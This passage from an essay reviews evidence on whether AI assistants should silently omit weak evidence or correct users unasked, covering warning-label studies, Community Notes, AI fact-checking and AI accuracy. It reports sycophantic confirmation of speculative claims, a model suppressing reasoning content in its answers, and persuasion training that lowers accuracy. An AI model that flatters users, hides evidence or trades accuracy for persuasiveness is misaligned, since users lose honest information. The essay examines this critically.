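The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave users with a distorted view of reality, inauthentic values or actions they might regret. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude had emphatically confirmed a speculative claim. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential more favorably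 than others. The study measured potential harm rather than actual harm, and it wasn't designed to count facts that Claude left out. It still suggests that an assistant trained on users' approval may fail them more often by agreeing with them than by filtering the evidence they see.

### Asking, disclosing and offering settings

An assistant can get a user's consent by asking. Before answering Omar, the assistant could ask whether he wants exact figures or a general idea. This takes him a few seconds and leaves the choice with him. For Grace's toast, asking would be more trouble than making the correction.

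Asking works less well for the supplement, because it is hard to ask whether she wants to hear about a weak trial without revealing that one exists. But revealing that may be enough. The assistant could add, "I left out one very small trial with no placebo group. Would you like to see it?" This tells her that the trial exists and why the assistant distrusts it, but not what it found, so there is little risk that she will overrate the result. A notice such as "some sources may be missing" would be useless, because it is true of every answer and gives her nothing to ask about.

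Settings let users decide in advance. Clark and colleagues propose describing each user's preferences by a profile with three parts:

E_u = ⟨r_u, p_u, t_u⟩

The number r_u, between 0 and 1, describes how the user balances two risks that Goldman distinguished, believing falsehoods and missing truths. At 0, she wants as little false information as possible, and at 1 she wants as much coverage as possible. The second part, p_u, ranks the ways of presenting an answer that she prefers, and t_u lists the aids she wants for judging reliability, such as citations. The assistant has a matching profile, E_s, which describes how it actually delivers information. A problem exists when the distance between the two profiles exceeds an acceptable limit, θ:

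d(E_u, E_s) > θ

If the supplement user had set r_u near 0, the assistant could claim some consent for leaving out the sixth trial, but if she had set it near 1, the omission would go against her stated wishes. The formula is more useful for describing the problem than for calculating an answer, because nobody knows how many missing citations equal a difference of 0.1 in r_u. A single number also can't express a sensible preference such as wanting weak evidence about side effects but not about benefits.

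Clark and colleagues examined the prompts that people share online to get assistants to cite good sources or express the right amount of doubt. People copy these prompts from one another without evidence that they work. The researchers also compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and products with their own framework, and found no adequate way for users to specify such preferences and no tool for checking whether the assistant had followed them. A user who asks to see weak studies and sees none can't tell whether the assistant found none or ignored the request. She could test it with a question about a field she knows well, but most people would use an assistant for subjects they know less about.

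Consent given through a setting can also become outdated. Someone who asks for brief answers while planning a vacation may not want a brief answer about chemotherapy six months later. Marchal and colleagues expect future assistants to learn users' habits over long periods and anticipate unstated needs. Such an assistant could ask fewer questions, but it would rely more on guesses about what the user has agreed to. It should probably check an old setting with the user before applying it to a serious medical question.

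## Do unrequested warnings and context make beliefs more accurate?

When the assistant told Grace that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, it gave her unrequested context. Adding context is easier to defend than leaving out a trial because it withholds nothing. But anyone who adds it to make people's beliefs more accurate still needs evidence that it does. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where companies put warning labels and notes on posts whether or not a reader wants them.

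### What discernment measures

Researchers usually show people a mix of true and false claims, ask which ones they believe, and calculate their discernment:

Discernment = average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims

Someone who believes 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 40 points. Discernment is a better measure than the number of false beliefs alone, because a person who rejects everything has no false beliefs but a discernment of zero.

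Discernment can mislead because it gives true and false claims equal weight, however common each kind is. Suppose a label cuts belief in false claims by 10 points and belief in true claims by 6. Discernment rises by 4 points. But if nine in ten of the claims a person meets are true, her average accuracy falls:

Change in accuracy = (0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 6) = 1.0 − 5.4 = −4.4 points

In an experiment where half the claims are false, the same label would raise average accuracy by 2 points. More generally, let a be the drop in belief in false claims, b the drop in belief in true ones, and f the share of claims that are false. The label improves average accuracy only if

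f > b / (a + b)

In the example, more than 37.5% of the claims would have to be false.

Average accuracy can also mislead. It gives a mistake about a cancer drug the same weight as a mistake about a film star. And where most claims are true, a slogan urging people to believe whatever they read would raise average accuracy. It is therefore best to examine changes in belief separately for true and false claims.

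### General warnings

Real interventions can follow the same pattern as the example. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Six groups each saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts contained fact checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news reports about misinformation. Everyone, including a control group, then rated three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

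In the United States, news reports that described misinformation without mentioning how rare it is lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points and in true ones by 0.13. By the formula above, such reports would improve a reader's average accuracy only if more than about 47% of the claims the reader saw were false. Fact checks that emphasized who had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 and in true ones by 0.11, which reduces that threshold to about 23%. Fact checks that emphasized the claim itself lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 and had no clear effect on belief in true ones.

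Only these two kinds of fact check improved discernment in the United States. In Poland, none of the six treatments improved it, and one kind of news report made it worse. In Hong Kong, the treatments had no clear effects on belief. Hoes and colleagues argue that because most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, even a small rise in general skepticism could do more harm than good.

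A general warning gives people a reason to doubt what they read but doesn't help them work out which claims to doubt. When the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" appears under every reply, it gives no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. It could still help a user who trusts the assistant too much in general. If she is 95% confident in every answer and only 85% are right, a disclaimer that lowers her confidence to 85% makes her better calibrated.

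Labels that describe where a text came from can also make people doubt true claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports experiments in which readers doubted headlines with that label even when the headlines were true or written by people, apparently because they assumed the headlines were written entirely by AI.

### Labels on particular claims

The evidence for specific labels is much better. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, some of whom saw warnings on most of the false posts. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These reductions are relative, so people who would have believed 30% of the false headlines without warnings would believe about 22% with them. Martel and Rand's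 earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), also concluded that labels generally work across party lines, though how well they work depends on their design and the content.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) reports that warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% even among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers. People who scored lower on the study's measure of trust were also less likely to choose to see warnings. The labels therefore improved the beliefs of people who were relatively unlikely to ask for them, as Ahlstrom-Vij's argument for interfering without consulting people requires.

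But these people might not refuse every kind of label. One explanation in the MIT summary is that they trust fact-checkers' skills but not their choice of headlines to check. If so, they might welcome labels from someone whose choice of headlines they considered fair.

Some people can also end up with less accurate beliefs even when accuracy improves on average. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* reports how young people in China responded to corrections of two false stories. For the first story, 41.4% moved toward the truth, 44.5% did not change their minds, and 14.1% moved the wrong way, mostly from uncertainty to believing the story. Some of them may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. If the burden-of-proof condition requires a benefit for everyone affected, a correction that improves accuracy on average may still fail it.

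### What people conclude from a missing label

Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post, so most false claims never get a label. Readers may take a missing label to mean that someone has checked the claim and found it true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a mathematical model to show that this inference can be rational.

Suppose a reader sees 100 headlines, of which 50 are true and 50 are false.

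1. Fact-checkers examine 20 true headlines and 20 false ones, make no mistakes, and label the 20 false ones.
2. That leaves 80 unlabeled headlines, of which 50 are true.
3. A reader who knows how the checking works should therefore raise her confidence in each unlabeled headline from 50% to 62.5%.
4. Her confidence has now risen in the 30 false headlines that nobody checked.
5. If the fact-checkers also mark the 20 headlines they found to be true, 30 true and 30 false ones remain unmarked. Her confidence in those should return to 50%.

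In their first study, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those six headlines from .220 to .187. Perceived accuracy rose to .229 for the false headlines without a warning and from .530 to .542 for the true ones. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning. When the researchers asked some members of this group about the unlabeled headlines, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified them.

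Whether the implied truth effect makes people less accurate again depends on what they read. Unlabeled truths gained about as much credibility as unlabeled falsehoods, so average accuracy would rise wherever most unlabeled claims are true. But the falsehoods that checkers miss also become more believable, and some of those may be the most harmful.

In the second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would share, not which they believed. A red "FALSE" stamp cut willingness to share false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share false headlines without a stamp rose to 36.2%. When the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect reversed slightly.

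An assistant that corrects only some of a user's mistakes could have a similar effect. Suppose Grace's toast also gives the wrong year for the couple's first trip to China. If the assistant corrects the claim about the Great Wall and doesn't mention the year, she may assume that it checked both. It could avoid this by saying it checked only the claim about the wall. She would then know that the missing correction doesn't mean the year is right, much as the "TRUE" stamps helped readers interpret headlines that had no warning.

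### Community Notes, sharing and belief

On X, volunteers called contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Other social media companies have adopted similar systems.

Most research on these notes measures how far posts spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin et al., 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note. It compared the 6,757 posts that received a public note with combinations of similar posts that did not. A note reduced later reposts by 46.1%. But many posts had already spread by the time the note appeared, so notes reduced total reposts by only 11.6%.

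Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

A fall in reposts doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate. A person may avoid sharing a post because the note attached to it would embarrass her, even though she still believes the post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review, concludes that there is too little data on how well notes work against misinformation. It also reports that notes can prompt angrier replies and draw attention to the accounts they correct.

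One experiment did measure belief. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 18 misleading posts and 18 accurate ones. Each group saw the misleading posts with either no warning, a brief flag from experts, a brief flag from other users, or a real community note explaining the problem. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of warning moved people's ratings in the right direction.

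| Warning on misleading posts | Improvement on misleading posts | Improvement on sound posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| User flag | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Community note | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

People trusted the user-written notes more than the expert flags, mainly because the notes included an explanation, not because other users had written them. The notes were also the most helpful for recognizing misleading posts. But they reassured people about accurate posts less than the flags did, so their overall advantage over the flags was too small to distinguish from chance.

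The figures for sound posts depend on the fact that every misleading post in the experiment had a warning, so a missing warning reliably meant that a post was sound. On X, many misleading posts have no note, so the same inference would often be wrong.

### Notes written by AI

AI now writes much of the context that X's users see. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system run by X's Community Notes team. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that contributors rated helpful enough to show publicly. Of the posts with such a note, 42% had only AI-written ones.

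These notes are partly requested. The AI writers receive posts where users have asked for a note or asked X's chatbot whether the post is true. Contributors then vote on which notes appear. But most people who see a note neither asked for it nor voted on it.

Contributors seem to like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes over three months. They compared its notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 contributors. Politically moderate contributors rated the AI's notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among people with more extreme views, especially on the right. The human notes usually appeared earlier and so attracted more ratings, but the AI's notes still scored slightly higher when the researchers counted only people who had rated every note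 on a post.

Neither study measured whether readers' beliefs changed. A contributor can rate a note helpful because it clearly states what she already thought, and a reader who believes the post may scroll past the note.

### From AI fact checks to conversations

The first large experiment on AI fact checks had disappointing results. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, others saw ones by people, and a control group saw none. Half judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest said whether they would share them.

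ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It labeled four true headlines false and the other 13 uncertain. Its fact checks did not improve people's discernment, while human fact checks raised it by 18 points. People who saw ChatGPT's fact checks became 13 points less likely to believe true headlines that it labeled false, and 9 points more likely to believe false headlines that it labeled uncertain.

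This result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5. The finding about human fact checks may stay relevant for longer. They helped almost entirely by making people more willing to believe true headlines, and hardly changed belief in false ones. An assistant that checks a user's draft might therefore help her as much by confirming what she got right as by correcting her mistakes.

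Conversations with later models produced larger changes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it mattered that the evidence came from an AI. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, which made no clear difference. After the conversation, confidence in conspiracy theories had fallen by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs by 5. But every participant received counterarguments, and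 the researchers excluded people who began with less than 50% confidence, so some of the fall could have happened without the arguments. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are talking to an AI.

These studies are encouraging about what evidence can do, but they only weakly support correcting people unasked. The participants had agreed to take part in research, and in Boissin and colleagues' experiment they also described the belief themselves and stayed to discuss it. A person who asks an assistant for a dinner recipe and mentions a conspiracy theory in passing has agreed to much less. The conversations also targeted only doubtful beliefs, so they don't show whether an AI with the same instructions would talk people out of true ones.

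*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) avoids the last problem by measuring how far people moved toward the truth on both true and false statements. People who received personalized replies from an AI bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group.

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot conversation with simpler corrections. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. One group received only links to sources, another read a written explanation, and a third talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a fact-checking assistant and asked about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving a verdict.

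Only the chatbot clearly improved discernment compared with a control group, and the gain was about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims, by similar amounts. The links reduced sharing without measurably improving belief, which is a good reason not to treat fewer reposts as evidence of more accurate beliefs.

### How long the effects last

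Some corrections last for months and others are gone within a week.

| Study | What people received | Result at a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conversation about a conspiracy theory they believed | The effect remained after two months |
| Hoes and colleagues, American group | Two posts with fact checks, tips or news reports | All effects had disappeared after one week |
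| Jaidka and colleagues | Links, an explanation or a conversation about false captions | No group had an advantage after one week |

Earlier research is just as mixed. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom whose effects were still detectable after two weeks, and Covid-19 fact checks whose effects vanished within weeks. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* that warnings on political stories helped briefly but that partisan bias returned with time.

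Part of the explanation may be that the later tests measured different things. Costello and colleagues retested the same belief each person had discussed. Most participants in Jaidka and colleagues' follow-up judged a claim they had not seen before, so they could do well only if they had learned to check captions themselves. A correction can permanently change someone's mind about one conspiracy theory without helping them recognize the next one. People may also remember an argument about something they care about better than a note on a photograph that researchers picked.

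Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the chatbot left people slightly worse off than the control group a week later. The evidence for this harm is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that the chatbot didn't help. The combined decline from the first test to the second was 0.10 points, which could plausibly be due to chance, and the results for individual countries varied with the method of analysis.

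A short-lived effect is enough if the person is about to act. Grace needs to know about the Great Wall only until she gives her toast. But if the correction of a medical myth wears off in a week, an assistant will have to repeat it to keep someone from believing the myth, which means more interference for the same benefit.

### Corrections in a private conversation

None of these experiments put people in the position of Grace, who received a correction when she had only wanted her toast shortened. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) comes closer. Its participants chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false statement about health or nutrition. They then received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot with the title "Dr." or from a web page. But Drew made the mistake, not the user. Every participant also received a correction, so the experiment can show which source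 works best but not how much better a correction is than no correction.

Studies of labels and notes on social media can't settle how a user like Grace would respond to a correction from her assistant. People in label experiments rate headlines one after another, so they have a reason to notice a warning. Grace is thinking about her toast and may delete the note without reading it. But she chose to ask this assistant for help, so she might trust its correction more than a stranger's note on X. She might also resent it, since the mistake was her own. After fifty trivial corrections, she might skip one about the dose of a medicine.

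A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could recruit people who want help with a draft that contains several true claims and one false one. They could then randomly give each person one of four replies:

- the edited draft alone
- the edited draft and a correction of the false claim
- the edited draft and a general reminder to check facts
- the edited draft and an offer to check the facts

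The researchers would ask about every claim in the draft, immediately and again a month later. Belief in the true claims would show whether the reminder had made people too skeptical. To test for implied truth, some drafts could contain a second false claim that the assistant didn't mention. Comparing the correction with the offer would be most useful for the debate about paternalism. If most people accepted the offer and ended up with equally accurate beliefs, the assistant would have little reason to correct them without asking. If those who most needed the correction turned the offer down, that would be the kind of case Ahlstrom-Vij's argument needs.

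## AI error and bias as limits on interference

A correction helps Grace only if the assistant is right about the Great Wall and she is wrong. Likewise, an omission improves a user's answer only if it leads her to the truth when she would otherwise have been wrong. Neither improves her answer if she and the assistant would have agreed anyway. The relevant measure is therefore how often the assistant is right when it and the user disagree, rather than its accuracy over all the questions people ask.

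### Accuracy in disagreements

Suppose a user would answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly on her own, and an AI system would answer 90 of them correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions she gets wrong are no harder than average for the AI.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 72 | 8 |
| The user is wrong | 18 | 2 |

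Suppose a user and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the user gets 80 right, the AI gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. On average, they disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 18 of those, or 69%. An AI that errs on one question in ten therefore errs in almost a third of the disagreements. If the AI gets only 75 questions right, they disagree on 35, and it is right on 15 of those, or 43%. A user who always deferred to this less accurate AI would lower her score from 80 to 75.

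Odds give the same result more quickly:

Odds that the AI is right in a disagreement = odds that the AI is right ÷ odds that the user is right

An accuracy of 90% is odds of 9:1, and 80% is 4:1. Dividing 9 by 4 gives 2.25:1, or 69%.

People and AI systems tend to make errors on the same cases, because some cases, such as a blurred photograph, are hard for both. Berger, Analytis and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, faked videos, news headlines and other matters in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). The AI systems were right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and in 13% the person was right and the AI wrong, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. These figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time and that both were wrong in about 10% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have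 been wrong in only about 7%.

The more accurate party is right in most disagreements, however much the AI's errors overlap with the user's. This is because the number of questions that only the AI gets right, minus the number that only the user gets right, always equals the difference between their scores. Greater overlap makes disagreements rarer and raises the share in which the more accurate party is right. But it also means that the AI and the user make more of the same mistakes, which their disagreements can't reveal.

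People in these studies could see the AI's advice and reject it. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Visible advice corrected people in about 7% of all cases and misled them in just under 3%. If the AI had settled every disagreement without their noticing, it would have corrected them in 21% of cases and misled them in 13%. Average accuracy would have risen further, to 77%, but people would have lost five times as many correct answers.

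A silent omission is closer to the second arrangement, since a user can't resist advice she doesn't know she is getting. This favors interference if only the average counts. But Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. It was more accurate than visible advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. In the supplement case, the second person could be a pharmacist, but the user has no reason to consult one about a trial she has never heard of.

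### How a high overall score can mislead

Assistants have little reason to interfere on easy questions, such as the boiling point of water, because users don't need protection from misleading evidence about them. Interference is tempting when the evidence is mixed or false claims are common, but an assistant may also be less reliable on those questions.

Suppose an assistant answers 900 routine questions with 95% accuracy and 100 contested ones with 70% accuracy. Its overall score is 92.5%. If users would get 80% of the contested questions right on their own, and errors are independent, the assistant is right in only 37% of its disagreements with users on those questions. A developer who cited the overall score to justify interfering on contested topics would make most of the affected users' beliefs worse.

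An average accuracy score can conceal much lower accuracy in one language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reporting in six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored above 93% overall, but the six chatbots averaged 79% on questions from the Hindi service and at least 89% on each of the others. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough. Their errors usually occurred because their search tools missed the relevant article or found an English one with different facts. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10%, from an English-language website, although the BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

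The researchers also added a small factual mistake to some of the questions about the United States and Canada. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. This matters for paternalism because users with mistaken beliefs are the ones an assistant would want to correct. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the mistakes but answered barely half of the questions correctly, so it is easier to notice a user's mistake than to give the right answer.

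Newer models may do better on both tests, but scores still vary widely by topic. In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) reported in September on research in which major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes its ten weeks of daily testing. Leading chatbots answered many of the 22 questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. However, several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated facts as current. Someone in Scotland who correctly believed that different rules applied there would be worse off if such a chatbot corrected her.

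### Knowing when not to answer

An assistant could avoid many bad interferences by interfering only when it is likely to be right, which requires good calibration. Chatbots once declined many questions about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that by 2025 they answered every prompt in its test of false news claims and were wrong 35% of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this habit separately from knowledge. The benchmark asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

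Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A more accurate model can also hallucinate more. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was slightly more accurate than its predecessor (67.2%, up from 65.4%) but also guessed more, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6%.

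These questions are deliberately hard, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use. But they suggest that a developer choosing a model to screen evidence should consider more than how much it knows. A model that declines to judge a trial it doesn't understand will leave the trial in the answer, which is safer than wrongly removing it.

Overstated findings are another form of poor calibration. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models' summaries generalize too broadly, which matters here because an assistant judges a weak study partly by comparing it with the strong ones. Suppose the five larger supplement trials all tested people under sixty, but the assistant summarized them as showing that the supplement doesn't help anyone. A small positive trial in older people would then look like a mistake when it might be an exception, and the assistant would leave it out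 because of its own overstatement.

### What AI forecasting changes

Joshi cited experts' poor forecasts as a reason to doubt that anyone has the broad competence that interference requires. AI systems have weakened that argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable in July 2026 from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation.

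*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that it couldn't compete with them. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his view.

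If an AI system can match the best human forecasters on questions about wars, elections and economies, it is probably more accurate than an ordinary user on many of them. That would also cast doubt on the claim that no one can judge well across fields.

The rest of Joshi's argument still stands, however. Tetlock's best forecasters were tentative, and good AI forecasters also give probabilities. A 70% forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, which is a reason to show people the contrary evidence. Joshi also holds that justified censorship requires a stronger position than knowing the claim is true, and a 70% forecast falls well short even of knowledge. A system can also be good at forecasting elections without knowing what a particular user knows, so that skill does little to prevent spillovers.

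The results also come from specially built systems, not from AI in general. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best and trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *The copier line* adds that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they saw when answering. If part of an AI system's skill comes from reading market prices, which many people set by betting on what they know, that part depends on those people continuing to see different evidence.

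### Political slant and omissions that suit governments

Random errors would make an assistant's interference unreliable, while slanted errors would make it push users in one direction. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans compare answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

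When the evidence on a question favors one party's position, an accurate answer will look partisan to people who don't know the evidence, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is inaccurate. An older method gives models a political questionnaire and places them on a left-right scale. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option, and that small changes in wording also changed the answers. Since users rarely ask an assistant to fill in a questionnaire, its score may not describe what they receive.

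OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades replies for specific faults instead of placing models on a political scale. These faults include dismissing the user's view, stating political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side when several are legitimate. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. That figure has the same weakness as a high accuracy score, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI was also checking its own product, so it has an interest in the result.

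None of these methods measures what evidence an assistant omits because it considers that evidence misleading. Testers could measure this directly with pairs of equally weak studies, one suggesting that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs and the other that it creates them. They could insert each study into otherwise identical search results and count how often the assistant mentioned it. A consistent difference would show slant in the omissions, regardless of how people judged the tone.

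Researchers have observed omission more directly in DeepSeek, a Chinese model that displays its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared the model's reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. DeepSeek's answers often omitted or reworded material from its reasoning, especially references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilization.

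State influence doesn't always shape chatbots' answers. NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. An assistant can therefore handle another country's propaganda well and still say too little about the government its developer answers to, so a test of one doesn't measure the other.

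### Persuasiveness and accuracy

An interferer must be persuasive as well as correct, and training an AI to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues, then checked about 467,000 of the models' claims. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to include more information. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced the accuracy of the models' claims.

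The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true, and the conversations still changed people's minds. An AI arguing against a false conspiracy theory has plenty of true evidence to use, but one that must argue for whichever side it is assigned may keep arguing after it runs out of good evidence.

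A developer that judged its corrections by how often users changed their minds could therefore see its measured success rise while more of the corrections became false.

### One mistake in millions of conversations

Suppose 1,000 doctors judge the sixth supplement trial independently, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it. About 100 will get it wrong, and their patients may learn of the mistake when they talk to other patients or see another doctor. If all the patients instead consult one AI assistant with the same 10% chance of error, the expected number of misinformed people is unchanged. But there is a 10% chance that all of them are misinformed, and in that case nobody they talk to will have heard anything different.

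If AI models make the same mistakes, consulting a second assistant helps less than consulting a second doctor would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shared sources may be one cause. In the BBC test, English Wikipedia was among the three websites the chatbots cited most in every region.

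An omission is harder for a user to notice than a false statement, which may conflict with something she knows. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) raises concerns about replacing a page of search results with a single answer, and argues that larger models become more convincing without becoming more knowledgeable. The forecasting results make the claim about larger models hard to believe, but the concern about single answers applies to an accurate assistant too, perhaps more strongly, because people check a source less as they come to trust it.

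Mistakes can also prevent the feedback that would expose them. If some people in the sixth trial felt dizzy and the assistant left the trial out, users who felt dizzy would be less likely to suspect the supplement or mention it to a doctor. Fewer doctors would then report the problem, and the assistant would find little evidence that the trial deserved attention. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review will dwindle as AI systems produce and check more of what people know.

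Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that assistants will use it. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and found that they gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject. Fact-checkers knew to look for these errors because they were public, but they can't correct an omission that no one has noticed.

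### Human sources are biased too

Defenders of interference can reply that this standard is unfair to AI. Newspapers have political leanings, doctors have favorite treatments, and friends repeat rumors. Without the assistant's help, the user would rely on such sources and might form a worse opinion. The reply is correct about the comparison, because the odds calculation measures the assistant against the user's actual accuracy, not against perfection. If biased sources have left her right only half the time, an assistant that is right 90% of the time will be right in nine out of ten disagreements with her.

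The flaws of newspapers are a reason to consult an AI assistant, but they don't justify the assistant in hiding things, because they don't show that users do better with an omission than with the same assistant's full answer. Human biases also vary, so a person who reads two newspapers can often see what each left out.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that a person should normally defer to an AI system with a proven record in a field. She should hold back if the question lies outside that field, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence the system probably didn't consider. Secrecy removes the checks that make this deference reasonable, because a user who doesn't know about the sixth trial can't tell that a sleep researcher who takes it seriously disagrees with the assistant, or that her father's falls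 might be evidence the assistant lacked.

### What the burden of proof requires, topic by topic

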